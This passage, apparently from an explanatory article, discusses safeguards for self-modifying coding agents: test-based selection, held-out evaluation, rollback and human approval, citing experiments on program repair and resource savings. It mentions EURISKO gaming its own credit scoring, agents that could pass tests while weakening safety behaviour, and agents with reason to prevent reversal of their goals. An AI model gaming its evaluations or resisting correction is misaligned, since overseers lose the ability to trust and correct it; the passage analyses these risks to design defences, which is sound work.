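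Recovery also depended on which version of the code the editor started from. From the same 42 faulty programs, six generations of editing the current code left 14 unsafe, while editing the founder left only one. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder. Another, Devstral 2, repaired its programs from either starting point.

In a longer experiment, systems that applied the full tests to every version, or returned to an older version that still passed, ended with programs that were correct and used over 43% fewer resources to run than the founder. This figure excludes the resources used for testing. The tasks were small and had exact rules for what was allowed, and every founder was correct, whereas few real agents start with a version known to be safe.

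### What tests, rollback and approval can do

Fixed tests are easy to repeat and catch the return of failures that someone has already thought of, but they can't reveal a danger that none of them covers, such as the new kind of permission. Running them on every candidate also takes computation. If testing a new version takes as much computation as serving 1,000 requests with the founder, a version that uses 43% less computation per request has to serve about 2,300 requests to save as much as its test used.

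Held-out evaluation, on tasks that neither the proposer nor the selection step has used, protects against changes that fit only the visible tests or score well by luck. It requires a supply of new tasks, because every decision based on held-out results gives the search some information about the tasks behind them. Held-out tasks also have to test the safety behaviour in question, because an agent could keep passing new coding tasks while refusing fewer harmful requests.

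Rollback limits how long a detected failure lasts. It discards whatever the later versions had gained, and designers have to store old versions and retest them, since an old version may be unsafe under new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the rules so that every stored program failed, the only safe choice was to pause until the editor produced one that passed. Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as deleting a customer's files.

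Human approval is most useful for changes to the goal, the evaluator or the safeguards, where a score may be no guide. Lenat discovered EURISKO's false credit by watching the program, which by its own numbers was a great success. But approval is slow. Spending half an hour on each of the 80 agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run would take 40 hours. A reviewer could also easily have approved the remembered permissions, which were safe at the time, so the person needs to be able to reverse a decision later. A realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would have a reason to prevent a reversal that affected its goal, so the controls for stopping and restoring the agent have to be outside the code it can rewrite.
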